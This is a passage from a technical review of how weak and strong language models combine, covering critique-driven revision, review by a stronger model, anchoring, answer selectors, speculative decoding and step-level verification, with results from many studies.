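| Qwen3 Coder Flash | 32.5% | 32.5% | 45.8% |

The first column counts a task as solved if any of the five attempts passed, so it shows what resampling would achieve if the same tests served as the verifier. Telling Qwen3 Coder Flash that its program had failed helped no more than sampling a fresh attempt. Sonnet 4.6 could often identify what had gone wrong from the verdict alone. Adding details helped all four models, but it helped much more for the two that were already better at using a bare verdict.

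The four models differed by at most 11 points with independent attempts, but by 52 points when the feedback included details. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will use criticism. Across 26 model-benchmark pairs outside programming, Yen and colleagues also found almost no correlation (−0.08) between the gain from extra independent attempts and the gain from feedback, although with so few pairs a moderate correlation in either direction is possible.

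Part of the problem was that some models hardly revised at all. Exact copies of the failed program made up 48% of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revisions, 6% of DeepSeek V3.2's and none of the other two models'. In one task outside the table, the instructions mistakenly left out the name of the function that the tests called, but the feedback showed it. Sonnet 4.6 renamed its function and passed, while Qwen3 Coder Flash described the mismatch as a copy-paste error and kept the old name.

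The researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 label 842 revisions from four benchmarks. It labeled 22% as satisfying none of the feedback, 34% some of it and 44% all of it. Even revisions in the last group often failed on tasks with many requirements, because fixing one error broke something that had been correct.

Criticism also has to contain something the weak model doesn't know. Yen and colleagues tested models on questions that required specialist knowledge from a supplied text, and counted how many initially missed requirements the models later met. The models met 36.5% of them through independent attempts, 36.8% after criticism from a model that didn't know the grading criteria, and 73.8% when the critic knew the criteria. A verifier without an answer key is in the same position as the uninformed critic when the requirements are hard to guess. It can do better on a mathematics problem, because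 it may be able to work out the right answer itself.

Models still get some questions wrong after feedback based on the correct answer. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten attempts at each question, with feedback after each wrong attempt. The feedback was a bare verdict, the model's own analysis of its error, or an analysis by GPT-4.1 mini. Both kinds of analysis drew on the correct answer, which the researchers masked if it appeared in the feedback. On a mathematics competition (AIME 2024), Llama-4-Maverick's accuracy was about 47% with a bare verdict and 73% with GPT-4.1 mini's analysis. On the science questions in GPQA, it was about 86% and 97%.

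All the models still levelled off below the accuracy they would have reached by using all the feedback. On multiple-choice questions they could have tried every option, but they often kept returning to one or two that had already been marked wrong. An automatic classification attributed 63–100% of the errors that Claude 3.7 never fixed to resistance to clear feedback, depending on the benchmark and whether the model used extended reasoning. The cause of this resistance remains unknown, and the models' confidence in their first answers didn't predict it. Drawing 25 new answers and discarding any that had already failed improved accuracy, but it stayed below the level that using all the feedback would have reached. A developer can do this with a list of rejected answers, without further criticism.

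Pointing to the faulty step may help more than criticising the answer as a whole. Hao-Yuan Chen's *Process Supervision via Verbal Critique Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the two using the same critic and found step-by-step criticism better by 8.5 to 12.1 points on three benchmarks. Weak models gained the most. GPT-OSS-20B rose from 11.7% to 70.0% on AIME 2025 with criticism from Gemma 4 31B, which scored 89.2% alone. Nemotron-3-Super, which scored 90.2% alone, never exceeded 80.0% with criticism from the slightly stronger GLM-5.1, as one would expect if the criticism led it to change correct answers to wrong ones.

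These results are uncertain because they come from single runs, and AIME 2025 has only 30 problems. The low starting scores are also doubtful. Another model in the study scored 26.7% with a single answer but 88.9% with a majority vote over five of its own answers and no critic. Such a large jump suggests that the single-answer score was too low, and the 11.7% may be too low as well.

Each level of detail added less in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), which tested feedback on deliberately damaged responses. Compared with a rewrite without feedback, telling a model that a problem existed resolved 3–10% more cases, describing the problem resolved 6–17% more, and explaining how to fix it resolved 9–32% more. The smaller model gained more from feedback than the larger one, the opposite of the programming results. One possible reason is that an instruction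 to change a particular passage is easier to follow than a failed test, which the model has to interpret.

Longer hints can be less useful. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) found that when small models wrote hints for themselves, longer hints were associated with smaller gains, partly because the models began to repeat themselves or add irrelevant statements. *Hint Tuning* (2026) gave a model progressively longer parts of a worked solution. For 68–75% of problems, a hint that led to success could stop working when lengthened. A few key steps in the hint mattered more than its total length.

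In *Pay for Hints, Not Answers*, Dong, Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-3B the opening of a solution written by Llama-3.3-70B. On mathematics, even short openings helped, and accuracy generally rose with their length. On programming, openings shorter than about 40% of the solution gave no reliable gain. The large model wrote these hints without reading the small model's attempt, so they aren't criticism. Much of the improvement is capability transfer, since a long enough hint gives the small model the answer.

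## Strong-model review compared with calling the strong model alone

In a revision loop, the weak model writes the final answer, so the result depends on how well it corrects its own errors. A developer can remove this limit by having the strong model review the weak model's answer and write the final one. But the strong model could also have answered the question directly, so the weak model's answer is worth paying for only if reading it makes the strong model more accurate.

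### Two ways to measure the gain

Suppose a weak model gets 40 of 100 questions right and a strong model gets 75 right. If the strong model is supposed to review the weak model's answers but ignores them and solves every question from scratch, 75 of the final answers are right. That is 35 points better than the weak model, but none of the gain comes from review.

Zhang and Shrestha therefore compare the final answer with two baselines:

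gain over the generator = final accuracy − the generator's accuracy alone

gain over the stronger model = final accuracy − the stronger model's accuracy alone

When the stronger model is the reviewer, the two are linked:

gain over the generator = capability gap + gain over the stronger model.

In the example, the gain over the generator is 35 points, all from the capability gap, and the gain over the stronger model alone is zero. If reading the weak answers misled the reviewer and lowered its score to 70, the gain over the generator would still be 30 points, even though the stronger model would have scored 5 points higher alone.

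The weak model can contribute a correct answer that the strong model lacks only on questions where the weak model is right and the strong one is wrong. The share of such questions is the headroom. If *d* is the share of questions that exactly one of the two models gets right, then

headroom = (*d* − capability gap) / 2.

Suppose exactly one model is right on 45 of the 100 questions. Since the strong model is ahead by 35, it is right on 40 of them and the weak model on the other 5. The headroom is 5 points, so always picking the better answer would get 80 right.

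Capability transfer covers questions that the generator gets wrong and the reviewer gets right alone, and for which the final answer is correct. Zhang and Shrestha define it by these outcomes, not by how the reviewer reached its answer. If the reviewer found the right answer by checking the generator's steps, the case would still count as capability transfer if the reviewer could also have solved the question alone.

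### Results for 48 pairs of models

Zhang and Shrestha tested 12 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. The questions covered mathematics (2,500), knowledge (2,500), code (832) and reasoning (901), and programs graded all the answers. They chose 12 pairs of models in each subject so that the capability gap and the headroom varied widely. The models in each pair answered every question alone and reviewed each other's answers, which gave 96 combinations of generator and reviewer.

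The largest gain over the generator came from Qwen3-8B reviewing Llama-3.1-8B in mathematics. Alone, Llama answered 40.9% of the questions correctly and Qwen 80.6%. The review raised Llama's accuracy by 33.2 points to about 74%, which was still 6.4 points below Qwen alone. The headroom in this pair was only 1.2 points, so using Llama's answers could raise Qwen's accuracy only slightly but could lower it a lot.

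Review by the stronger model improved on the generator in 42 of 48 cases, but on calling the stronger model alone in only one. In the table, a difference counts only if its 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

| Final answer | Stronger model reviews | Weaker model reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Less accurate than the generator | 1 | 22 |
| No clear difference from the generator | 5 | 18 |
| Better than the generator, worse than the stronger model | 22 | – |
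| Better than the generator, level with the stronger model | 19 | – |
| Better than the stronger model | 1 | 8 |

The dashes mark outcomes that can't occur when the weaker model reviews, because the generator is then the stronger model. Seven of the eight successes in that column came from pairs no more than 7 points apart. In close pairs, a weaker reviewer succeeded mainly by leaving correct answers alone. On questions that only the generator could solve, the final answer stayed right 92% of the time in the successful pairs and 72% in the pairs where review did harm.

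On average, review by a stronger model produced accuracy 7.6 points above the generator's and 3.1 points below what the stronger model achieved alone. This shortfall appeared in all four subjects, ranging from 1.7 points in knowledge to 4.5 in mathematics. Each additional 10 points of capability gap was associated with a gain over the generator that was 8.2 points larger and a gain over the stronger model that was 1.8 points smaller. Reporting only the gain over the generator would therefore make review look most effective in the pairs where it falls furthest short of the stronger model alone.

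### Where the accuracy is lost

The average results can be sorted by which model was right alone. These figures are for the stronger model reviewing the weaker one, per 100 questions, with the four subjects weighted equally:

| Right when answering alone | Questions | Final answers right | Change from the strong model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models | 42.3 | 40.4 | −1.9 |
| Only the strong model | 18.2 | 8.4 | −9.8 |
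| Only the weak model | 7.6 | 5.8 | +5.8 |
| Neither model | 32.0 | 2.9 | +2.9 |
| All questions | 100 | 57.5 | −3.0 |

(Rounding explains the difference between −3.0 and the published −3.1.)

The reviewer used the weak model's knowledge. It kept about three quarters of the correct answers that only the weak model had found, and it solved a few questions that both models had got wrong on their own. Together, these gained 8.7 points. But the reviewer also lost more than half of the correct answers that only the strong model had found on its own, which lowered the score by 9.8 points, and it lost another 1.9 points on questions that both models had answered correctly.

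On questions that only the strong model can solve, the reviewer kept its own correct answer 46% of the time in this table (8.4 of 18.2). Zhang and Shrestha report 40% because they average over pairs, which gives more weight to close pairs, where such questions are fewer and the rate is lower. The reviewer kept 60% of these answers in pairs at least 14 points apart and 33% in closer pairs. However, the widely separated pairs have about twice as many of these questions (30% against 14%), so the reviewer lost a correct answer on roughly 12 questions in 100, compared with 9 in closer pairs. This helps explain why a larger gap made review worse, even though reviewers with a large lead relied more on their own answers.

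The prime question is one of those that Qwen3-8B answered correctly alone but got wrong as a reviewer. It copied Llama's incomplete list, even though the prompt included a warning that the proposed solution might be incorrect. Because Llama's answer was also wrong, the review shows zero gain over the generator on this question and looks harmless, although it did worse than Qwen alone.

### Testing for anchoring

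Zhang and Shrestha attribute most of these losses to anchoring, the tendency to follow an answer one has been shown. When a stronger reviewer lost a correct answer that the weak model had missed, the final answer was the weak model's wrong answer 53% of the time. The reviewer lost more correct answers when its own solution was long. The length of the weak model's answer and the model's confidence in it made no clear difference.

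Few of the correct answers that a reviewer loses are lost just because it is answering a second time with a different prompt. The researchers tested this by having models review their own answers. On 1,000 mathematics questions, Qwen3-8B correctly answered 254 that Ministral-8B missed. It kept 253 of those correct answers when it reviewed its own solutions, but only 157 when it reviewed Ministral-8B's. Across 11 combinations of generator and reviewer, self-review kept nearly all such answers in mathematics and 91% in knowledge, while reviewing the other model's answers kept 65% and 44%, respectively.

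The review prompt also told the model to retain a correct solution, which could have encouraged it to defer to the generator. In four combinations, the researchers removed that instruction and asked the reviewer to commit to its own answer before using the generator's. The reviewer then kept 55% of the correct answers that only it had, compared with 61% under the original prompt. It gave up a correct committed answer only once in 144 cases. But the committed answer often already differed from the one it gave alone, and more than half of these changed answers matched the generator's.

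This result is less favourable to commit-first prompts than Chenyu Zhou's test on GSM8K, where they prevented nearly all wrongful acceptances. The tasks differ, and in mathematics Qwen3-8B often skipped the commitment, writing one on only 211 and 310 of 500 questions. Still, telling a model to ignore an answer already in the prompt can't guarantee an independent solution. A developer who needs one should request it in a call that omits the weak model's answer.

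In another test, the researchers added a third call to this procedure, which showed the reviewer its own earlier answer alongside the generator's. On questions that only one model could solve, a strong reviewer was then 1 to 2 points more accurate than it was alone, depending on which answer came first. It recovered many of its right answers but also returned to many of its wrong ones. A weak reviewer was less accurate than under ordinary review because it returned to its own wrong answers more often.

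A model that has already answered a question can still be swayed by other models' answers. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) had four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answer multiple-choice questions, then showed them the answers of six simulated peers. When the peers disagreed with one another, the models abandoned 15.6% of their correct answers. When all six gave the same wrong answer, the models abandoned 62.9%. Unanimous correct peers had a smaller effect, raising the share of wrong answers that the models corrected from 32.7% to 51.5%.

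That comparison may exaggerate the asymmetry, because the questions a model gets wrong at first are usually harder. The effect also varied by model. When all the peers agreed on a wrong answer, Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 95.5% of its correct answers and Gemma-2-9B only 18.4%. Six peers who agree put more pressure on a model than a single generator does, but these peers gave no reasoning, whereas a reviewer reads a full solution that may look convincing.

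### Choosing between two independent answers

A developer can also have both models answer alone and then pick one of the two answers. This still takes two calls, but neither model sees the other's answer, so neither answer can influence the other. Zhang and Shrestha built a selector, a small statistical model that estimates the probability that each answer is right. It uses features such as the length of each answer, the probabilities the models gave to their own tokens, and whether the two answers agree. It returns the weaker model's answer only if that answer has the higher estimated probability.

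The researchers measured the cost of a call as the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens read and written. Relative to the stronger model alone, the averages were:

| Method | Cost | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger model reviews the weaker | 2.8 times | −3.0 points |
| Weaker model reviews the stronger | 2.6 times | −1.6 points |
| Selector | 1.9 times | +1.2 points |

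The selector was significantly more accurate than the stronger model in 19 of the 48 pairs and less accurate in none. It was 4.2 points more accurate than review by the stronger model and cost about 30% less.

Review is expensive because the strong model has to read the weak model's entire answer and then writes nearly as much as it would have written alone. Even for a developer who already has the weak answer, the review call costs more than asking the strong model the question directly. The cost measure counts tokens read and tokens written equally, which overstates the disadvantage of review for many users. When the researchers gave written tokens four times the weight of read ones, review by the strong model cost 2.2 times as much as the strong model alone, which was still more than the selector cost.

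However, the selector captured only about 15% of the available headroom, and training it requires labelled questions, meaning questions with known answers. In mathematics and knowledge, each pair's selector was trained on 1,000 of them. A simple rule that needs no labels, picking the answer whose tokens had the higher average probability, was 3.7 points less accurate than the stronger model alone. Zhang and Shrestha argue that labelling is no extra burden, because a developer also needs labels to find out which model is stronger. That is reasonable when the models are close in accuracy. If they are 20 points apart, though, about a hundred labelled questions would usually be enough to find out, and training a selector would require many more. The selector also needs token probabilities, which not every commercial service provides.

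A separate judge model can read both answers instead. JEV, a closed judge model, was 4.1 points more accurate than the stronger model alone, for a fee of 4 to 21 cents per 1,000 questions. It doesn't need training for each pair of models, but it is a third model, so its result doesn't show what the original two can achieve together.

### Two reviewers with the same score alone

A model's accuracy alone doesn't determine how well it reviews. *Who Should Verify?* (Bui and Mai, 2026) compared reviewers on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini each got 803 right when answering alone. Both then reviewed the same answers from a model the study calls Haiku-5-5.

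| | Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right alone | 803 | 803 |
| Wrong drafts repaired | 98 | 93 |
| Correct drafts spoiled | 122 | 66 |
| Right after review | 762 | 813 |

The final score equals the drafts' score plus the errors the reviewer repaired, minus the correct answers it spoiled. The drafts must therefore have had 762 − 98 + 122 = 786 correct answers, and the second column gives the same number (813 − 93 + 66). Both reviewers were therefore slightly stronger than the model they reviewed. They repaired nearly the same number of errors, but Haiku 4.5 spoiled almost twice as many correct answers. Its final score was 24 answers below the drafts' score and 41 below what it scored when answering alone.

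GPT-5.4-mini answered 10 more of the 1,000 questions correctly when it reviewed a weaker model's work than when it answered alone. This 1-point gain could easily be due to chance. When Bui and Mai ranked the possible procedures on 700 other questions, a model answering alone ranked above this review.

The gain also depended on which model wrote the drafts. The study's accuracy figures imply that GPT-5.4-mini fell from 803 to 755 when it reviewed the weaker GPT-5.4-nano, and Haiku 4.5 fell from 803 to 750. Haiku-5-5 fell less, from 786 to 780. The pattern for GPT-5.4-mini agrees with Zhang and Shrestha's finding that a larger capability gap makes a gain over the stronger model less likely.

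These losses are probably larger than they would be on an ordinary test, because the questions came from a subset that 10–85% of a panel of 79 models had answered correctly, which favours questions on which models disagree. The reviewers also saw a short justification with each draft, so the effect can't be attributed to the answer alone. But whatever the questions, a team choosing a reviewer would need to test the complete procedure on labelled examples, because two models that score equally when answering alone can differ by 51 correct answers as reviewers.

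### Claude and Codex reviewing each other's code

The 12 models in Zhang and Shrestha's study are small by current standards, and commercial coding tools use far more capable ones. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested two of these in July 2026: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 running in the Codex coding tool. Both used high reasoning effort. The 116 tasks were recent programming-contest problems rated medium or hard. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft and wrote the final program, but couldn't run any code.

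| Writer | Reviewer | Tasks solved | Fixed | Broken | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | none | 71.6% | – | – | $0.19 |
| Codex | Codex | 84.5% | 21 | 6 | $0.31 |
| Codex | Claude | 89.7% | 26 | 5 | $0.44 |
| Claude | none | 91.4% | – | – | $0.23 |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 3 | 3 | $0.39 |
| Claude | Codex | 82.8% | 3 | 13 | $0.38 |

Claude's review raised Codex's score by 18.1 points, slightly less than the 19.8-point capability gap between the two models. Claude alone solved 106 tasks, two more than the pair, at about half the cost and in less time (86 seconds per task against 112). A difference of two tasks out of 116 doesn't show that the pair is less accurate than Claude alone. The two may well be equally accurate, which would put the pair among the 19 cases in Zhang and Shrestha's study where review matched the stronger model. Even so, a developer who can use Claude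 has no reason to pay for a Codex draft.

Codex solved 15 more tasks after reviewing its own drafts, and 21 more after Claude reviewed them. Some of the improvement from Claude's review may therefore have come from fixing errors that any second look would fix, rather than from Claude supplying its own solutions. In one fix that the researchers inspected, Claude had only removed formatting marks that prevented the grader from reading the program. Claude's own drafts left less to fix, perhaps because it spent more than twice as long on them.

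In the opposite direction, Codex's review reduced Claude's score by 8.6 points. In some of the examples the researchers read, Codex replaced a working approach with one that failed. The prompt required the reviewer to return a complete program every time, which may have encouraged rewriting. Letting the reviewer first decide whether to change anything might prevent some of these failures, but the researchers didn't test this.

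Product announcements often don't report how the strong model performs alone. In April 2026, GitHub introduced Rubber Duck, a feature in which GPT-5.4 criticises the plans and code of a Claude model, which then revises its own work. On a set of difficult software problems, the feature closed 74.7% of the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the more capable Claude Opus 4.6. GitHub gave no score for GPT-5.4 working alone, so the result doesn't show whether a developer would do better by giving GPT-5.4 the whole task.

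### Extended reasoning and stronger models

Apart from a few checks, Zhang and Shrestha turned off the Qwen3 models' extended reasoning. A model that reasons at length might examine a draft instead of following it. On 500 mathematics questions, turning reasoning on raised Qwen3-8B's score when working alone from 414 to 482.

With reasoning on, the reviewer still scored 2.8 points lower when reviewing Llama-3.1-8B than when answering alone, but anchoring on Llama's answers seems to explain little of the drop. Of the questions that the reviewer had answered correctly alone and Llama had got wrong, it still got 93% right, compared with 77% without reasoning. It gave Llama's answer on only 3 of the 18 that it lost. Some of the others may have been lost by chance, since these runs used random sampling and a model that solves a question once may fail the next time. When Qwen3-8B reviewed the stronger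 Qwen3-32B, whose reasoning was still off, it gave the generator's answer on 14 of the 21 questions where it lost a correct answer. Reasoning may protect a strong model against a weak one's mistakes, but the evidence is thin because it covers only one model on one subject.

With extended reasoning, every model tested got 96–98% of these questions right on its own. When both the generator and the reviewer used it, accuracy after review was within 1 point of the stronger model's accuracy alone in all six combinations. The models made so few errors that it is hard to tell from these questions whether review helps or harms.

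There is also likely to be little room for improvement when the strong model solves nearly every problem. Chen (2026), in *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool*, drew 30 answers from each of three models for every problem in MATH-500. Two Nvidia reasoning models, with 9 and 49 billion parameters, both scored 96.1%, and Llama-3.3-70B scored 76.2%. Always using the model with the highest success rate on each problem would have raised accuracy about 1.3 percentage points above that of the best single model. With only the 49-billion-parameter model and Llama to choose from, the gain would have been about 0.6 points.

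Chen's repeated samples also show that headroom is easy to overestimate. A strong model that misses a question once may get it right on the next attempt, so comparing single answers overstates how much the weaker model adds. Calling the 9-billion-parameter model three times produced at least one correct answer as often as calling each of the three models once. Zhang and Shrestha recorded one answer per model, so part of their average headroom of 7.5 points may be achievable by calling the strong model again.

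All the studies above use tasks that a program can grade by comparing answers or running tests. They provide little evidence about essays, designs or research plans, where there is no simple way to score the strong model's work alone. A draft could help more on these tasks by supplying ideas the reviewer wouldn't have had, or it could anchor the reviewer just as strongly.

### When gain over the generator is the right measure

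Comparing review with the strong model alone is relevant only if the strong model could do the job alone. A reviewer may receive a report based on interviews or private records it can't consult, or a large program that would take a lot of work to rewrite. In such cases the work already exists, and its owner wants to know how much the review improves it. Song's experiment with planted errors was such a case, since the strong model had no separate answer to give.

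The same applies to a strong model that a developer can afford to use only briefly. Having it just accept or reject the weak model's samples, or take over only on doubtful questions, can cost less per question than having it answer every question. Lower accuracy than the strong model's may then be acceptable, provided the developer knows the strong model's score and can see how much accuracy is lost in exchange for the saving.

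Correcting an answer can also be more valuable than single-answer accuracy suggests when later work builds on that answer. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents chains of 20 requests, each of which built on the code from the last. Requests that started from broken code failed about twice as often as those that started from working code. Telling the agents when their work had failed and allowing them one repair raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%.

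However, those warnings came from hidden tests, which a model reviewer may not be able to replace. When Cuadron and Gupta asked models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, to accept or reject finished code, the models were right only 53% of the time.

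## Checking tokens and steps, and calling the strong model only when needed

Having the strong model review every answer in full is expensive. It can cost less to have it check short pieces as the weak model writes them, or to use a cheap test to select which answers to send to it. Developers use these methods mainly to save time or money, but some can also change accuracy.

### Speculative decoding

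A large model writes one token at a time, and each token takes a full pass through the model. Much of that time often goes on moving parameters out of memory, which leaves the processor partly idle. The model can therefore compute its probabilities for several proposed tokens in about the time it needs to write one. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, use this spare capacity as follows:

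1. A small draft model writes γ tokens, one after another.
2. The large model, called the target, computes its own probabilities at all of those positions in a single pass.
3. Working from left to right, the system accepts each drafted token *x* with probability min(1, *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)), where *p* is the target's distribution and *q* the draft model's.
4. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement from the positive part of *p* − *q*, scaled up to sum to 1. If it accepts the whole draft, it draws one extra token from the target's distribution.

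Suppose the next token can only be "yes" or "no". The draft model gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the target model gives each 0.5.

| | "yes" | "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Draft model's probability (*q*) | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Target's probability (*p*) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of acceptance once drafted | 5/7 | 1 |
| Drafted and accepted | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Drawn as a replacement | 0 | 0.2 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.5 |

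The draft model writes "yes" too often, so the system rejects some of those tokens. Rejections happen 20% of the time, and the system always replaces the rejected token with "no", because only "no" has a positive *p* − *q*. The resulting probabilities of "yes" and "no" match the target model's exactly.

The same argument works for any two distributions. The system drafts and accepts *x* with probability min(*p*(*x*), *q*(*x*)), and the replacement step produces *x* with probability *p*(*x*) − min(*p*(*x*), *q*(*x*)). These probabilities sum to *p*(*x*), however poor the draft model is.

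Speculative decoding therefore makes the large model faster but, by design, not more accurate. Acceptance depends on the two models' probabilities, not on whether a token is right. If the draft model finds a correct answer that the target would almost never write, the system will almost always reject it, so the headroom goes unused.

### How much time it saves

The acceptance rate α is the average chance that the system accepts a drafted token. In the example it is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. If this chance is the same at every position and independent of the others, the expected number of tokens per pass of the target is

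1 + α + α² + … + α^γ = (1 − α^(γ+1)) / (1 − α).

With α = 0.8 and γ = 4, each pass yields 3.36 tokens on average, compared with one in ordinary decoding. The speedup is smaller because the draft model also takes time. If it takes a fraction *c* of the target's time per token, the speedup is the average number of tokens per pass divided by 1 + γ*c*. With *c* = 0.05, the speedup is 2.8.

A more accurate draft model has a higher acceptance rate but takes longer to run. Leviathan and colleagues tested three draft models with T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model, on translation from English to German. These are the results with γ = 7 when the models always chose the most likely token:

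| Draft model | Parameters | α | *c* | Predicted speedup | Measured speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-small | 77 million | 0.75 | 0.02 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| T5-base | 250 million | 0.80 | 0.04 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| T5-large | 800 million | 0.82 | 0.11 | 2.5 | 1.7 |

The smallest model was the best choice, even though the target rejected its tokens most often. In most other uses of verification, a better generator is more useful.

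The method increases the total arithmetic. In the example with γ = 4, the target processes five positions to produce 3.36 tokens, which is about 1.5 times the usual work per token, before counting the draft model. The method therefore doesn't help when there is no spare computing capacity.

Later systems keep the exact guarantee but change the source of the drafts. In *Accelerating Large-Scale Reasoning Model Inference with Sparse Self-Speculative Decoding* (2025), the large model drafts for itself in a mode that uses fewer computing resources, which gave 1.36 times the throughput of earlier systems.

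Developers can also give up some exactness for speed. Leviathan and colleagues describe a lenient version that multiplies *q* by a factor below 1 before comparing it with *p*. With a factor of 0.1, no token can be more than ten times as likely as it is under the target. In their translation test, this factor raised the speedup from 2.5 times to 5 times. The output no longer follows the target's distribution, so its accuracy can differ from the target's.

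### From tokens to reasoning steps

In *ConfSpec*, Liu and He (2026) argue that matching tokens is too strict for reasoning, because two models can word the same valid step differently. Instead, the weak model can write a whole step, such as one line of a calculation, which the strong model accepts or redoes. Step-level checking gives up the exact guarantee of speculative decoding, so the result can be worse or better than the strong model's own answer.

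Small error rates add up over a long solution. If a weak model gets each of ten steps right 80% of the time, and one wrong step ruins the solution, it succeeds 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11% of the time. If a perfect checker reviews each step and the model gets up to three tries per step, it gets each step right with probability 1 − 0.2³ = 0.992 and the whole solution right 92% of the time. Three tries at the whole solution would succeed 29% of the time, because each new try also throws away the steps that were right.

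Real checkers make mistakes, and the kind of mistake affects how often the weak model finishes with a correct solution. The table shows how often the same weak model would do so under three checkers.

| Step checker | Three tries per step | Five tries | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 92% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Rejects 10% of correct steps | 80% | 98% | 100% |
| Accepts 10% of wrong steps | 74% | 78% | 78% |

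As with whole answers, extra tries make up for rejecting a correct step but not for accepting a wrong one, and later steps also build on the accepted error. A high TNR is therefore worth some loss of TPR in step-level checking, as long as extra tries take little compute.

### The guarantees in *Verify to Amplify*

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *Verify to Amplify*, prove theorems about this kind of retrying when the verifier has to learn its task. Their results rest on three main conditions:

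- An expert can judge each step from the problem and the earlier steps alone.
- The class of verifiers that the learning method considers includes one that always agrees with the expert.
- On most problems, the generator has at least some minimum chance of writing a correct next step after any correct partial solution it produces.

The minimum chance can be low. Suppose it is 20% and a solution has ten steps. Without a checker, the generator might complete a correct solution only once in ten million attempts. With a perfect checker and 31 tries per step, it would succeed at least 99% of the time. Several generators can share the work, perhaps with one handling the algebra and another the geometry, as long as one of them has the required chance at each step.

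But under the third condition, a logically valid step that leads nowhere can't count as correct, because the generator would have no good way to continue from it. If the generator lacks an idea essential to a problem, the condition fails for that problem, and no number of retries will help.

During training, the generator writes candidate steps and the verifier accepts or rejects them. An expert then labels steps, and the verifier learns from its mistakes. Afterwards, the system works without the expert and answers "I don't know" if it runs out of tries at any step. With probability at least 1 − δ, training produces a system for which

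chance of a wrong solution ≤ ε_s

chance of "I don't know" ≤ *u* + ε_c + ε_s + δ.

Here *u* is the share of problems on which the generator doesn't meet the third condition. ε_s is the error allowance for accepting wrong steps, and ε_c is the allowance for rejecting correct ones. Both get smaller with more training problems. As in the table above, rejecting correct steps mostly leads to a missing answer, while accepting wrong steps can lead to a wrong answer.

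A method that never accepts a wrong step makes ε_s zero, but it can be slow to learn. In the worst case, it makes 999 mistakes, all wrongful rejections, when choosing among 1,000 possible verifiers. A method that may also accept wrong steps makes only about ten mistakes. For some classes of verifiers, allowing a single wrongful acceptance removes nearly all wrongful rejections.

The verifier also has to train on the consequences of its own verdicts. When it wrongly rejects a step, the generator may behave differently afterward, for example by proposing a plausible but wrong step. Records of conversations with a perfect verifier contain no wrongful rejections, so a verifier trained only on those records gets no examples of what happens after one. Balcan and colleagues construct a case in which such a verifier accepts far more wrong steps than one trained interactively on the same number of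 examples.

The paper contains no experiments, and its expert is a reliable source of labels, such as a person. A developer could use a strong language model instead, but "correct" would then mean "accepted by the strong model", so the guarantee would cover agreement with that model even where it is wrong.

### Systems that check steps

SpecReason, a system from 2025, has the large model grade each drafted step from 0 to 9 and rewrite those below a threshold. According to *SSR* (2025), it ran 1.5–2.5 times as fast as the large model and improved accuracy by up to 9.9%. Liu and He found much worse results with a 1.5-billion-parameter draft model and a 32-billion-parameter target, both distilled from DeepSeek-R1. These are averages over five benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming:

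| Set-up | Accuracy | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Target alone | 82.0% | 1.00 |
| SpecReason, threshold 7 | 64.8% | 1.72 |
| SpecReason, threshold 9 | 76.5% | 0.96 |

With the lower threshold, the system was faster but lost 17 points of accuracy. With the higher one, it was both less accurate and slightly slower than the target. A high score for a drafted step was evidently not enough to show that the step was right.

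Liu and He's own system, ConfSpec, compares two versions of each step. The draft model writes several steps ahead, and the target writes its own version of each in parallel. The draft model then judges whether the two versions are equivalent, and the target judges instead when the draft model is unsure. In a test on mathematics, the 1.5-billion-parameter draft model's verdicts matched the target's in only 56% of cases. The draft model's confidence was at least 0.9 in 61% of cases, and 81% of its verdicts in those cases matched the target's.

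ConfSpec ran up to 2.24 times as fast as the target and matched its accuracy. But the target still writes a version of every drafted step, so the system saves time by working in parallel and doesn't use the target any less. *From Tokens to Steps* (2026) avoids that work by scoring drafted steps with the models' internal signals, such as token probabilities, and has the target write new candidates only after a rejection.

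In November 2026, Mao, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Vanguard*, tested step-level checking on agents that operate websites and phones from screenshots. A model with 2 billion parameters proposes four versions of the next step. A judge estimates the probability that each is right, and the system keeps the best one if its probability is high enough. Otherwise an 8-billion-parameter model writes the step. The main judge was JEV, the closed judge model that Zhang and Shrestha also tested, but the researchers also tried the 8-billion-parameter model as the judge. These are the shares of correct steps on Mind2Web, a set of web tasks:

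| Set-up | New tasks | New websites | Steps written by the 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B model alone | 42.4% | 43.8% | none |
| 8B model alone | 64.4% | 63.3% | all |
| 2B drafts, 8B judges | 65.5% | 65.1% | 22–23% |
| 2B drafts, JEV judges | 66.5% | 66.8% | 23–26% |

In the third row, a strong model checks a weak one. This setup scored slightly but not significantly higher than the strong model alone, and the strong model wrote fewer than a quarter of the steps. On phone tasks, it did significantly worse than JEV as a judge. The 8-billion-parameter model gave nearly every step a probability close to 0 or 1, so changing the threshold had little effect.

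With JEV, again as a third model alongside the pair, the improvement over the 8-billion-parameter model was significant on the new websites and on both sets combined. When the judge was not given the screenshot, the system was no more accurate than the 8-billion-parameter model alone.

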